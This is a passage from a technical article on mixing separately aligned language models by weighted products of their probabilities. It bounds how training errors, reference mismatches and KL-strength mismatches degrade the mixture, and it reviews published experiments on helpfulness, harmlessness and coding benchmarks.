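The assumption is literally true only when developers sample responses from ρ itself and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The surviving examples then follow ρ exp(r/β), and fine-tuning on them aims at the ideal component. Keeping only the highest-scoring samples is a cruder version of this. Examples written by people or by unrelated models have no such connection to ρ. For a component trained on them, the preference weight is better understood as how strongly the mixture should imitate the examples, and developers have to choose it by trying several weights on real prompts.

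## How errors in the components reach the mixed model

Mixing passes the components' training errors on to the mixed model. In Theorem 4, Shi and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage. The theorem is true, but its published proof contains a faulty step. A simpler argument avoids that step and proves a stronger result.

### The bound and its conditions

Suppose that all components share the reference ρ and the KL strength β, and that two conditions hold for every prompt and every component:

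- |log π_i(y|x) − log p_i(y|x)| ≤ L for every response y
- KL(ρ‖π_i) ≤ C and KL(ρ‖p_i) ≤ C

The theorem then states that the plain mixture falls short of the optimum by at most 2 exp(C) L.

L bounds the training error on every response, however unlikely. If the ideal component gives some string of gibberish a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the trained one gives it 10⁻³⁰, L is at least 23, even though neither will ever produce the string in practice.

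C bounds how far the components are from the reference. Shi and colleagues treat it as a small constant because the KL penalty and early stopping keep models close to ρ. However, the penalty limits KL(π‖ρ), while C bounds KL(ρ‖π), which can be much larger. For example, with a uniform reference over three responses, rewards of (2, 0, 0) and β = 0.1, the ideal component p almost always gives the first response. KL(p‖ρ) is then about 1.10, the maximum for three responses, but KL(ρ‖p) is 12.2, which makes the factor exp(C) about 206,000.

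The theorem also uses an unusual unit. Its proof divides the objective by β, so the loss it limits is the KL divergence from the mixture to the optimum. For the objective J used so far, the loss is

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*),

where π* is the optimum. This identity, which *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) also derives, follows directly from the formula for J in the first section. In units of reward, the bound is therefore 2β exp(C) L.

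### Where the proof fails

The proof needs an upper bound on the average of Σ_i w_i log(p_i/π_i) under the ideal mixture. To get one, it replaces the weighted geometric mean ∏ p_i^{w_i} with the weighted arithmetic mean Σ w_i p_i, which is at least as large by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM). But the proof multiplies the mean by the summed log-ratio, which is negative wherever the components give a response too much probability. For those responses, a larger mean makes the product smaller, so the result need not be an upper bound.

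The AM–GM step fails in the example from the first section. The ideal components are (0.787, 0.107, 0.107) and (0.107, 0.787, 0.107), with equal weights. Suppose that training halves each component's probability for C and rescales the rest. The average that the step is supposed to bound is then 0.059, which exceeds the step's "upper limit" of 0.032. The proof later uses the same step with the roles of π_i and p_i exchanged, and the same objection applies.

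The step is also unnecessary because the sum Σ_i w_i log(p_i/π_i) is at most L for every response, so its average is at most L under any distribution.

### A direct argument

Write δ_i = log π_i − log p_i for the training error of component i, and h = Σ_i w_i δ_i for the mixed error. Then

∏_i π_i^{w_i} = ∏_i p_i^{w_i} · exp(h).

The actual mixture π_w is therefore the ideal mixture π* with each response reweighted by exp(h):

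π_w(y|x) = π*(y|x) exp(h(x, y)) / E_{π*}[exp(h)].

Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, h always lies between −L and L. So does log E_{π*}[exp(h)]. The log-ratio of π_w to π* is the difference between the two, so it never exceeds 2L, and neither does its average:

KL(π_w‖π*) ≤ 2L.

For small errors, a variance argument gives a better result. Let q_t ∝ π* exp(th), which moves from the ideal mixture at t = 0 to the actual one at t = 1. The first derivative of log E_{π*}[exp(th)] with respect to t is the mean of h under q_t, and the second derivative is its variance. Integrating by parts gives

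KL(π_w‖π*) = ∫₀¹ t Var_{q_t}(h) dt.

A quantity that stays between −L and L has a variance of at most L², and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half. Therefore

KL(π_w‖π*) ≤ L²/2.

Both bounds hold without any condition on C. The first also implies Theorem 4 as stated, because exp(C) is at least 1. The quadratic bound is smaller when L is below 4.

Both inequalities were already known for softmax distributions in general. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves the linear one, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) contains the quadratic one. Sharper versions use the error's range R, its largest value minus its smallest. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) shows that the divergence is at most R, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and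 colleagues, 2025) shows that it is at most R²/8. The range suits mixtures better than L does, because adding the same constant to h for every response does not change the mixed model.

To compare the bounds, suppose training stops halfway for both components in the example, so that each log-ratio is half its ideal size. Each trained component then gives its favored response probability 0.576 and each of the others 0.212. This makes L = 0.688, C = 0.474 and R = 0.5. The table gives divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

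| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Theorem 4: 2 exp(C) L | 2.21 |
| Linear bound: 2L | 1.38 |
| Quadratic bound: L²/2 | 0.237 |
| Range bound: R²/8 | 0.031 |
| Actual KL(π_w‖π*) | 0.020 |

The first component gives A too little probability and the second gives it too much, so their errors partly cancel when mixed. The range bound comes close because it uses the errors that remain after mixing.

The change from quadratic to linear growth is inherent to the problem. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a case where one of two actions is better by a margin Δ and the learner cannot tell which. The learner's losses under the two possibilities sum to at least 2β log cosh(Δ/(2β)). This bound grows with the square of Δ when Δ is small and in proportion to Δ when it is large.

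Errors also reach the mixture when components are exactly optimal for slightly wrong rewards. If no reward is off by more than d, the mixture's loss is at most 2d and also at most d²/(2β). With a weaker KL penalty (smaller β), small reward errors can therefore cause more loss, but never more than 2d. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) analyzes such errors for a single model by the same method, integrating along a path of intermediate policies.

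Shi and colleagues also derive a corollary about expected calibration error, which they define as the average gap between a model's probability for a response and the true probability, over responses that the model itself produces. The mixture's calibration error exceeds the optimum's by at most 4√(exp(C) L). With the direct bounds, this limit becomes the smaller of 4√L and 2L. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the original limit is uninformative once L reaches 1/16, even if C = 0, while the new one remains informative until L reaches 1/2. Both limits are useful mainly for short answers, such as a choice among four options. No single long response has a high probability, so for long answers this calibration error is close to zero however bad the model is.

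### From one response to 200 tokens

Small per-token errors can add up to a large error over a whole response. Suppose each response has 200 tokens and the mixed error has magnitude 0.05 at every token. If the error is positive throughout some responses and negative throughout others, it totals 10 or −10, so L = 10 and the linear bound is 20 nats.

A bound of 20 nats is too large to be a useful guarantee, but it is close to the true worst case. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a class of responses a total probability of 4 in 100 million, and h is 10 for that class and −10 for everything else. The actual mixture then produces this class 95% of the time, and the divergence is about 16 nats.

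Errors that remove responses increase the divergence much less. If the mixture never produces a class of responses that should have a probability of 10%, L is infinite, but the divergence is only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Such an omission can still matter to users, for example if the missing responses are refusals of dangerous requests.

If the errors at different tokens are instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, they largely cancel. Their variances add up to 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5. The total is close to normally distributed, and for a normally distributed h the divergence is exactly half the variance, so here it is about 0.25 nats. Errors of the same size per token can therefore produce a divergence of about 0.25 nats or as much as 16 nats, depending on whether they are independent.

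Decoding one token at a time offers some protection against the bad case. The decoder renormalizes at each token, which removes any error shared by all the candidate tokens. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. If the mixed error at any single token is at most ℓ, each token contributes at most ℓ²/2, and n tokens contribute at most nℓ²/2. For ℓ = 0.05 and n = 200, this is again 0.25 nats, but without assuming independence. Methods that sample from the product of whole-response probabilities, such as the sequential Monte Carlo method of Chan and colleagues, avoid the token-by-token approximation but lack this protection, so errors can accumulate over the full response.

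Uneven errors weaken the protection. Five tokens with an error of 1 each can contribute 2.5 nats, ten times as much as 200 tokens with an error of 0.05 each. A small average error per token is therefore poor evidence that a component is safe to mix.

This guarantee also compares the actual mixture with a token-by-token mixture of ideal components, which itself differs from the optimum. An ideal component's next-token probabilities depend on each token's future value, meaning what the token makes possible later in the response. The future values for a weighted sum of rewards are generally not the weighted sum of the future values for the separate rewards.

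Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, bound the resulting loss. They assume that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features, and they search for the best exponents λ_k instead of fixing them at the preference weights. Their bound has three parts:

- the error in representing the optimal next-token values as a combination of the components' values
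- the gap between the preference weights and the exponents' shares, |λ_k|/Σ_j |λ_j|
- a penalty for negative exponents

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight, because its last two parts can remain even when the representation is perfect. They also treat the components as exact, so the bound has no term for training error. The bound in Theorem 4 shrinks to zero with L, but it does not account for the token-by-token approximation. *Collab* (2025), which switches between aligned models instead of multiplying them, has a separate bound.

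With greedy decoding, an error of at most ℓ in the log-probabilities can change the chosen token only if the two most likely tokens differ by less than 2ℓ in log-probability. For ℓ = 0.05, the second most likely token must have at least 90% of the probability of the most likely one. Most small errors therefore have no effect on greedy decoding, but one changed token changes the context for every later token.

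### When mixing averages errors out

Mixing can bring the result closer to its ideal than the components are to theirs. Suppose each component's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two components have correlation c. With weights that sum to one, the variance of the mixed error is

Var(h) = σ² [c + (1 − c) Σ_i w_i²].

If each component's error has variance σ², averaging two equally weighted components with independent errors reduces the variance to σ²/2, and averaging ten reduces it to σ²/10. With a correlation of one half between errors, the variance is 0.75σ² for two components and still 0.55σ² for ten. If the errors are identical, averaging doesn't reduce the variance. Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. Two components with independent errors and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a combined variance of 0.82σ².

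The components' errors are plausibly independent when they come from random sampling during separate training runs, but much less plausibly so when they come from a common source, such as annotators who favor long answers whatever the objective. Consider an ideal mixture that ends its response with probability 0.005 at each token, for an average length of 200 tokens. If both components give the end-of-text token too low a probability, by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, so does their mixture, and the average length rises to about 540 tokens. If only one of two equally weighted components has this bias, the average is about 330 tokens, and it would return to 200 only if the other component had the opposite bias.

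The KL divergence for the 540-token case is only 0.72 nats, so even a modest divergence can come with an obvious change in behavior when all of the error is in the same direction.

The relevant variance is taken under the distributions between the ideal mixture and the actual one. A component may be accurate on the answers it typically gives but inaccurate on the compromises that a mixture produces. Theoretical work often handles such differences with a coverage condition, which limits how much more probable a response can be under a policy than under the reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses a global version that applies to all policies and a local one that applies only to policies within a set KL divergence of the reference.

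The global condition cannot hold with a useful constant for text. For any response, there is a policy that always gives it, so every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/K, where K is the limit on the ratio of a policy's probability to the reference's. K must therefore be at least the number of possible responses. The local condition is weaker, but the ratios for individual tokens still multiply over a response. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Errors measured on samples from the reference are therefore a weak guide to errors in the mixture, and it is better to measure them on the mixture's own output.

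### How corrected exponents amplify errors

A corrected mixture multiplies each training error by its component's exponent, so h = Σ_i a_i δ_i. If the references are known exactly and the errors are independent with equal variance σ², then

Var(h) = σ² Σ_i a_i².

The table shows this for the two components from the section on KL strengths, with β_1 = 0.5, β_2 = 2 and equal preference weights. The last column gives each mixture's divergence from its own error-free version, taken as half the variance and assuming σ² = 0.5.

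| Mixture | Exponents | Σ a_i² | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Corrected, no reference | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Corrected, β = 1 | 0.25, 1 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, β = 0.25 | 1, 4 | 17 | 4.25 |

Reducing the target β from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the divergence caused by the error, measured in nats, by 16. The loss in units of reward is β times the divergence, so it rises by a factor of four. The worst-case error also grows. If every training error is at most L, the mixed error can reach L Σ|a_i|, which is 5L when the exponents a_i are 1 and 4.

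A correction can therefore do more harm than good. In the three-response example, the plain mixture loses 0.209 of the attainable value at β = 1 because it balances the objectives wrongly. The exponents 0.25 and 1 remove that loss but add about 0.28σ² by amplifying the components' errors, so they help only if σ² is below roughly 0.74. The reference-free exponents need less compute, remove nearly all of the loss and add only 0.09σ², so they help up to a σ² of about 2.3.

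These figures apply if both components have errors of the same size. If errors are instead proportional to the log-ratios, a large β shrinks the errors along with the log-ratios, and the larger exponent only restores the errors to their usual scale.

Negative exponents add to the variance when errors are independent, but they can cancel errors that models share. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, analyze this for contrastive decoding, a method that favors tokens on which a strong model is more confident than a weak one. It gives the strong model the exponent 1 + λ and the weak model −λ. Let the strong model's logit errors have standard deviation ε and the weak model's kε. If the errors are independent, the combined variance is

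(1 + λ)² ε² + λ² k² ε².

For λ = 0.5 and k = 1.5, this is 2.8 times the strong model's own variance. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the combined standard deviation is (1 − λ(k − 1))ε, and the variance is 0.56 times the strong model's. Tao and colleagues therefore use two closely related versions of one model, whose mistakes should be similar. In their tests on models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, contrastive decoding alone changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.2 percentage points, so any cancellation had only a small net effect.

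Shared errors may also explain why Shi and colleagues could use preference weights as extreme as 5 and −4 and still get coherent text. Both components started from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, so they probably had many errors in common. If their errors had been independent, these weights would have multiplied the error variance by 41.

### Adding the other mismatches

The same calculation covers different references and different KL strengths. Suppose the user wants the optimum for the reference ρ_0 and the KL strength β, but the developer uses the plain mixture anyway. Its total error is

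h = Σ_i w_i δ_i + Σ_i w_i log(ρ_i/ρ_0) + Σ_i w_i (1/β_i − 1/β) r_i,

up to a constant for each prompt. The three sums come from imperfect training, mismatched references and mismatched KL strengths. The bounds R and R²/8 still apply to the total, as does the integral formula.

Errors from different sources add up in the mixed model, but the loss they cause together can differ from the sum of their separate losses. In the earlier reference example, ρ_1 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), ρ_2 = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), β = 1 and the weights are equal. Suppose the user chooses ρ_0 = ρ_1. Half-finished training alone, with ρ_1 as the reference for both components, causes a loss of 0.006 nats, and the reference mismatch alone causes a loss of 0.081 nats. Together they cause a loss of 0.164 nats, almost twice the sum, because both errors favor response C. If they had favored different responses, they would have partly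 canceled. A developer who tests each mismatch separately and finds it tolerable may therefore still get a poor mixture.

A reference mismatch is also unlikely to average out, because two checkpoints with different tendencies differ in the same direction at many tokens. In the earlier example, a style difference grew to 20 over 400 tokens. Training errors would have to be very large to matter as much.

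If the reward functions are available, developers can estimate the total error without knowing any ideal component. They sample several responses to each prompt from the mixture and compute

log π_mix(y|x) − log ρ_0(y|x) − r_w(x, y)/β,

where π_mix(y|x) is the probability with which the decoder actually produced the response. For a perfect mixture, this quantity is the same for every response to a given prompt. Half of its variance within prompts estimates the divergence from the optimum, provided the variance is small, and multiplying by β converts the result into reward. Because the calculation uses the decoder's own probabilities, it also includes the token-by-token approximation. It requires sampling at temperature 1, since greedy decoding produces only one response per prompt, and it cannot reveal good responses that the mixture never produces.

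## What experiments with real models show

The check at the end of the previous section requires the reward functions and the decoder's own probabilities. The tests below instead score MOD's responses with reward models or benchmarks. These scores show whether mixing is useful, but they are much weaker evidence of how close a mixture comes to the optimum.

### PPO components from one checkpoint

Shi and colleagues tested their best-matched components on two tasks, Reddit Summary and Helpful Assistant. Within each task, the components shared a supervised Llama-2-7B reference model and a PPO recipe, so their nominal KL strengths also matched. The assumption that training reaches an exact optimum did not hold, because every run ended after 100 batches.

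For Reddit Summary, one component learned to write good summaries and the other to stay faithful to the post. The test compared MOD with two other methods, using eleven weightings and 2,000 prompts. Parameter merging averages the two networks' parameters into a single model. Retraining runs PPO on the weighted reward, once for each weighting. MOD's trade-off curve generally lay above the curves for both.

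MOD could beat retraining, which a plain mixture is supposed to approximate, because retraining used the same short PPO recipe and also stopped before its optimum. A mixture can also get more reward just by moving further from the reference. The gap between MOD and a retrained model therefore doesn't measure the mixture's error, whichever of them is ahead.

Mixtures with good rewards could still produce odd text. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the equal mixture's summary mentions a "potential gold digger" who does not appear in the post or in either component model's summary.

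In the Helpful Assistant task, three component models were trained, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With two objectives at a time, MOD beat parameter merging on every pair but trailed retraining when balancing harmlessness against humor. With all three weighted equally, MOD's average reward was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for merging. The paper's abstract reports this as a 12.8% improvement.

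The table compares these weighted rewards with two simpler strategies. One picks a component at random for each prompt, with probabilities equal to the preference weights. The other always uses the component with the highest weighted reward. The columns for both strategies can be calculated from the components' own scores.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humor) | MOD | Parameter merging | Random component | Best single component |
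|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
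| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.37 |

MOD beat the random choice at nine weightings and tied at the tenth, so it does more than alternate between its components. However, a single component earned a higher weighted reward than MOD at all ten weightings. At equal weights, the humor model alone scored 0.66.

This would not be surprising even with ideal components. In the three-response example from the first section, the first component alone has an average reward of 0.894, while the optimal mixture has only 0.845. The mixture is still better on the regularized objective because its KL divergence from the reference is 0.081, compared with 0.433 for the first component. Judging MOD by the objective it is meant to maximize therefore requires the KL divergence as well as the reward. Shi and colleagues did not measure the divergence, arguing that MOD yields no policy to sample from. That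 is true of greedy decoding, but with sampling at temperature 1, they could have estimated the divergence by averaging log π_mix − log ρ over the samples.

At all ten weightings, MOD's responses were less helpful than those from parameter merging, but more harmless and more humorous. At equal weights, MOD scored 0.15 for helpfulness, 0.50 for harmlessness and 0.67 for humor, while merging scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46. The helpfulness component may have a smaller spread of log-ratios than the other two, which would give it less influence than its preference weight suggests. Equal KL coefficients don't prevent this, because the three reward models use different scales. But the pattern could equally come from merging favoring helpfulness. Measuring the spreads would distinguish between these explanations.

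### DPO components, some of them stopped early

For a safety test, Shi and colleagues again used two DPO components with the same reference model, here Alpaca-7B, and the same training recipe. One component learned from pairs labelled by which response was better, the other from pairs labelled by which was safer. They mainly compared MOD with MODPO, which retrains for each weighting by inserting one component's implicit reward into the DPO loss for the other objective. On 200 prompts, MOD scored slightly below MODPO's average over three training runs.

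Shi and colleagues also tested the same models with weights far outside the usual range, raising the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 5 while lowering the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 7.28 | −8.26 | 15.54 |
| 2, −1 | 7.45 | −11.96 | 19.41 |
| 3, −2 | 8.59 | −13.47 | 22.06 |
| 4, −3 | 8.68 | −13.78 | 22.46 |
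| 5, −4 | 7.49 | −14.88 | 22.37 |

The theory allows helpfulness to drop, as it does in the last row. Each step adds the difference between the two rewards to the objective, so for ideal components only the expected difference has to rise. The measured difference rose until the fourth row and then stayed flat, which matches the theory fairly well given that separate reward models did the scoring. The parameter-merged model broke down at the last three weightings and repeated a single word.

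Shi and colleagues also accidentally tested the wrong mixing rule. They trained some components with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, instead of the KL penalty. To avoid numerical problems, their code mixed these components with the ordinary KL rule as an approximation. MOD still generally beat parameter merging.

In the experiment where training was deliberately stopped early, the components were three DPO models trained from one Mistral-7B checkpoint on pairs ranked by helpfulness, complexity or verbosity. An equal mixture beat every component on all five attributes, averaging 59.5 compared with 57.0 to 59.0 for the components. With the Jensen–Shannon components, the mixture again beat every component on all five and averaged 59.4. For two other divergences, where the code did use the matching rule, the best component had a higher average than the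 mixture.

Mixing may have averaged out some of the components' errors, as the previous section explained. But this is an easy test, because the components had hardly specialized and so their objectives conflicted little. The one trained for complexity scored 40.96 on complexity, and the other two scored 40.81 and 40.54. The experiment also didn't include fully trained versions of the components, so we can't tell how much early stopping hurt performance.

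### Two sizes and two training methods

The TÜLU experiment has the largest mismatches, because it mixes a supervised coding model, CodeTÜLU-2-7B, with two larger DPO models, HH-13B for safety and Ultra-13B for general quality. Shi and colleagues do not report the starting checkpoints or β values of the DPO models.

They tried three weightings, which they say they did not choose carefully. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems. All scores are percentages, and lower is better for ToxiGen.

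| Model or weights (Code, HH, Ultra) | CodexEval | GSM | BBH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU-2-7B | 41.68 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| HH-13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Ultra-13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44.0 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

All three mixtures solved more BBH problems than any component. The same was true of all three mixtures in a smaller experiment without Ultra-13B, which scored from 53.8 to 56.4. Mixing mismatched models can therefore improve performance, probably because the models make different mistakes. Ensembles in general have this benefit, and the results don't confirm the formula for the optimum, since none of the components was trained with BBH performance as its objective.

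The main result for the last weighting is an improvement of 7.9% to 33.3% over CodeTÜLU-2-7B on three tests. The 33.3% improvement is on GSM, where the mixture scores 44.0, still below both 13B models.

The coding results are hard to explain. At nearly equal weights, the mixture scored 21.95 on CodexEval, lower than all three components. It solved 36 of the 164 problems and HH-13B solved 43, a gap that chance could explain. The weighted average of the components' scores is a better comparison. That average is 31.7, or about 52 problems, and a shortfall of 16 problems is harder to attribute to chance. The second weighting scored almost exactly its weighted average of 35.4, and the third scored 45.12, well above its average of 38.0. The third also solved about six more problems than CodeTÜLU-2-7B alone, but chance could explain that difference too.

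Different references could explain the drop. If the two 13B models started from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint supplied two thirds of the anchor at nearly equal weights, and it was probably a weaker coder than CodeTÜLU. But the experiment without Ultra-13B counts against this explanation. With a weight of only 0.25 on the code model, the 13B checkpoint's share was even larger, yet the mixture scored 28.66, close to its weighted average of 30.1. (The scores make sense only if the first of the two listed weights belongs to the code model.)

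A mismatch in scale fits somewhat better. If DPO moved Ultra-13B much further from its reference than it moved HH-13B, Ultra-13B could dominate the code model when the two had equal weights but not when the code model had a weight of 0.57. This would lower the coding score towards Ultra-13B's 27.4. The actual score of 21.95 is nine problems lower still, so a scale mismatch would not explain the whole drop without some bad luck or another cause.

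Mixing token by token could be that other cause, and it would do damage even with ideal component models. Three models may each prefer a different correct program, and mixing their predictions at every token can produce text that starts as one program and ends as another. A single inconsistent variable name is enough to make a program fail, whereas a chat response with a comparable error would still be usable.

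Finally, there may be nothing to correct, because a user who gives coding a weight of one third has asked for a compromise. Maximizing a weighted reward doesn't guarantee any particular benchmark score.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the code model differs from the others in size, training method, reference and scale, and every change in the weights changes the anchor as well as the rewards. Three reruns at the nearly equal weighting would narrow them down. One would divide the exponents by the measured spreads, another would divide out the references, and a third would sample from the product of whole-response probabilities. If one of these restored the coding score, the problem it corrects would be the main cause.

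### Failures that other groups report

Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most severe failure in *EMORL*. They trained three versions of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, to reply to people seeking counselling. The rewards were for reflecting what the client had said, empathy and fluency, each scored from 0 to 1. They then searched for the mixing weights that gave the highest average of the three scores.

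| Method | Average score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base before training | 0.331 | 0.485 |
| Mixing logits, best weights | 0.593 | 0.158 |
| Parameter merging | 0.698 | 0.432 |
| Mixing hidden states (EMORL) | 0.791 | 0.655 |
| Retraining with equal weights | 0.840 | 0.750 |

As described, the components' training matches reasonably well. All of them started from the same checkpoint and were trained with a KL penalty, although Kong and colleagues give no coefficient. They stopped each run when it converged, after about 13,200 examples for reflection, 7,100 for empathy and 4,800 for fluency.

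Yet the comparison with EMORL's own method casts doubt on the result for logits. EMORL takes a weighted sum of the models' last hidden states, the internal vectors from which a final layer computes the logits, and passes that sum through the final layer. In T5 this layer is linear. The three models probably share it, because they are low-rank adapters on one pretrained model. If they do, applying the layer to a weighted sum of hidden states gives exactly the weighted sum of the logits, so the two methods should produce identical text with the same weights and greedy decoding. The gap between 0.593 and 0.791 would then have to come from the search for weights, the decoding settings or an implementation error, not from mixing logits.

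If the two methods are equivalent, EMORL's good result supports mixing logits, but not with exponents equal to the preference weights. The user's goal was an equal average, but the best weights from five training runs averaged 0.94 for reflection, 0.59 for empathy and 0.09 for fluency. Rescaled to sum to one, these are 0.58, 0.37 and 0.05. Part of this imbalance may come from differences in scale between the components. The search also left out the KL penalty, so the weights it found are not estimates of the corrected exponents.

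Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, tested MOD on a different goal, the worst-case reward, which is the reward of whichever objective scores lowest. They used Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, as the reference and trained one GRPO component for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. MOD had a lower worst-case reward than Uniform, a baseline that gives the objectives equal weights.

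Uniform works differently from MOD. It samples 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest average predicted reward. The predictions come from a value function, a network trained on the same rewards later used to score the responses. Uniform takes about ten times as long per token as generating with a single model, whereas MOD runs only two models. MOD was also not designed to maximize the worst case, and Son and colleagues tried it at six weightings, none with equal weights.

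The component models may have been a larger problem than the mixing formula. Son and colleagues also trained a GRPO model directly on both rewards, and its KL divergence from the reference was 336, an average of at least 1.3 nats per token for responses of at most 256 tokens. Its worst-case reward was 0.78, compared with 1.12 for the Uniform baseline, so this training recipe did worse than the baseline even without mixing. If the single-objective components moved similarly far from the reference, each would give very low and unreliable probabilities to much of the text that the other favored. GRPO's usual KL penalty and its rescaling of rewards, described earlier, would add further mismatches. A search guided by value functions beat this mixture, but that result does not show that the mixing formula was at fault.

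Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, compared MOD with their own method on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o scoring each from 1 to 10. They report that LLMdoctor's trade-off curve lies above every other method's. They describe MOD's components only as separately trained models. Other baselines in the comparison used DPO models trained from Alpaca-7B with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the list of common settings gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times smaller. With DPO at such a small β, the learning rate largely determines how far a model moves from its reference, so the quality of the components is hard to judge.

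LLMdoctor's decoding rule is itself a weighted product. It multiplies the probabilities of a large base model by those of smaller models, one for each objective, with adjustable exponents. In the main experiments, the base model had an exponent of 1 and the guiding model 0.8. These sum to 1.8, which makes the distribution sharper than a plain mixture, whose exponents sum to 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against multiplying probabilities. It mainly tests the benefit of Shen and colleagues' way of training the guiding models and of being free to choose the total exponent.

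*Merge and Guide* tests its method on Reddit Summary and Helpful Assistant, two tasks on which MOD did well, using Llama-2-7B and the same reward models. It reports that the method outperforms existing ones. However, it trains the method's components on combinations of rewards and chooses the guidance strength from five values using validation data. A plain mixture of single-reward models has neither advantage, so comparing the two tests the training recipe as much as the way of combining models.

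*Merge and Guide* started PPO for the Llama-2 tasks with a KL coefficient of 0.2 and stopped early if the KL divergence reached a target. The label "initial KL coefficient" suggests that the coefficient changed during training. If it did, component models with identical configuration files may have ended with different KL strengths. In the paper's question-answering task with T5-large, training on factuality alone made the divergence rise faster and ended sooner than training on a combination of rewards. The model trained on the combination also scored higher on factuality than the factuality specialist, although the mixing formula assumes that each specialist is the best available model for its own reward.

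### A test that would separate the mismatches

None of these experiments varies the reference, the KL strength or the training length while holding the other two fixed. The tests of DeRa by Liu and colleagues come closest, but they vary the KL strength of a single model. A factorial experiment, which trains a component under every combination of the three conditions, would separate their effects and show how they interact.

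The first component stays the same, with reference ρ_0 and KL strength β. The second has two settings for each factor, which gives eight versions. The table shows what the theory predicts for a plain mixture with equal weights.

| Factor | Matched setting | Mismatched setting | Predicted effect | Correction to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | ρ_0 | A second checkpoint ρ_2 of the same size | Adds ½β log(ρ_2/ρ_0) to the reward | Divide out ρ_2 |
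| KL strength | β | β/4 | Effective weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | Exponents w_iβ_i/β |
| Training length | Full run | One sixteenth of the updates | Second component has too little influence | A larger exponent |

The rewards should be functions that a program can compute exactly, such as the measures of formality and vocabulary that Hamidieh and colleagues used. The experimenter then knows the true weighted reward and can apply the variance check from the previous section. The experimenter can create ρ_2 by fine-tuning the base model on example answers in a different style. Unlike the TÜLU mix, this changes the reference without also changing the tokenizer or model size.

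One control mixes ρ_0 and ρ_2 directly, without any alignment training, to measure how much of the response to the weights comes from the references alone. The other is the fully matched pair, which shows how far a mixture falls short for reasons other than mismatch, mainly the token-by-token approximation and the training error that remains after a full run. Any further shortfall in the other seven pairs comes from the mismatches.

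Each pair needs testing at several weightings, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with both the plain and the corrected mixture. Reporting both rewards and the KL divergence from ρ_0 would avoid the ambiguity in the Helpful Assistant results. Models retrained on the weighted reward are a useful comparison, but they have training error too, so the variance check is a better measure of distance from the optimum.

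The combinations matter because the individual effects are unlikely to be additive. In the idealized model of PPO, the size of the log-ratio is proportional to (1 − e^{−ηβt})/β. Suppose β = 1 and a full run has ηt = 16. Reducing β to 1/4 then makes the log-ratios 3.9 times as large after the full run, but only 1.4 times as large after one sixteenth of it. Correcting for the fourfold difference in β would therefore work after the full run but badly overcorrect after the shorter one. An experiment that varied β only among fully trained components would not reveal this overcorrection.

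The experiment needs a moderate amount of compute. The short version of a component can be an early checkpoint from its full run, as long as the learning rate is constant. With three random seeds, the experiment needs three runs for the first component, twelve for the second and nine for models retrained at three weightings. Shi and colleagues needed three GPU workers for 18 hours per PPO run and two for 3 hours per DPO run. At those rates, the 24 runs would take about 1,300 worker-hours with PPO or 144 with DPO.

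## Choosing a remedy when exponents are not enough

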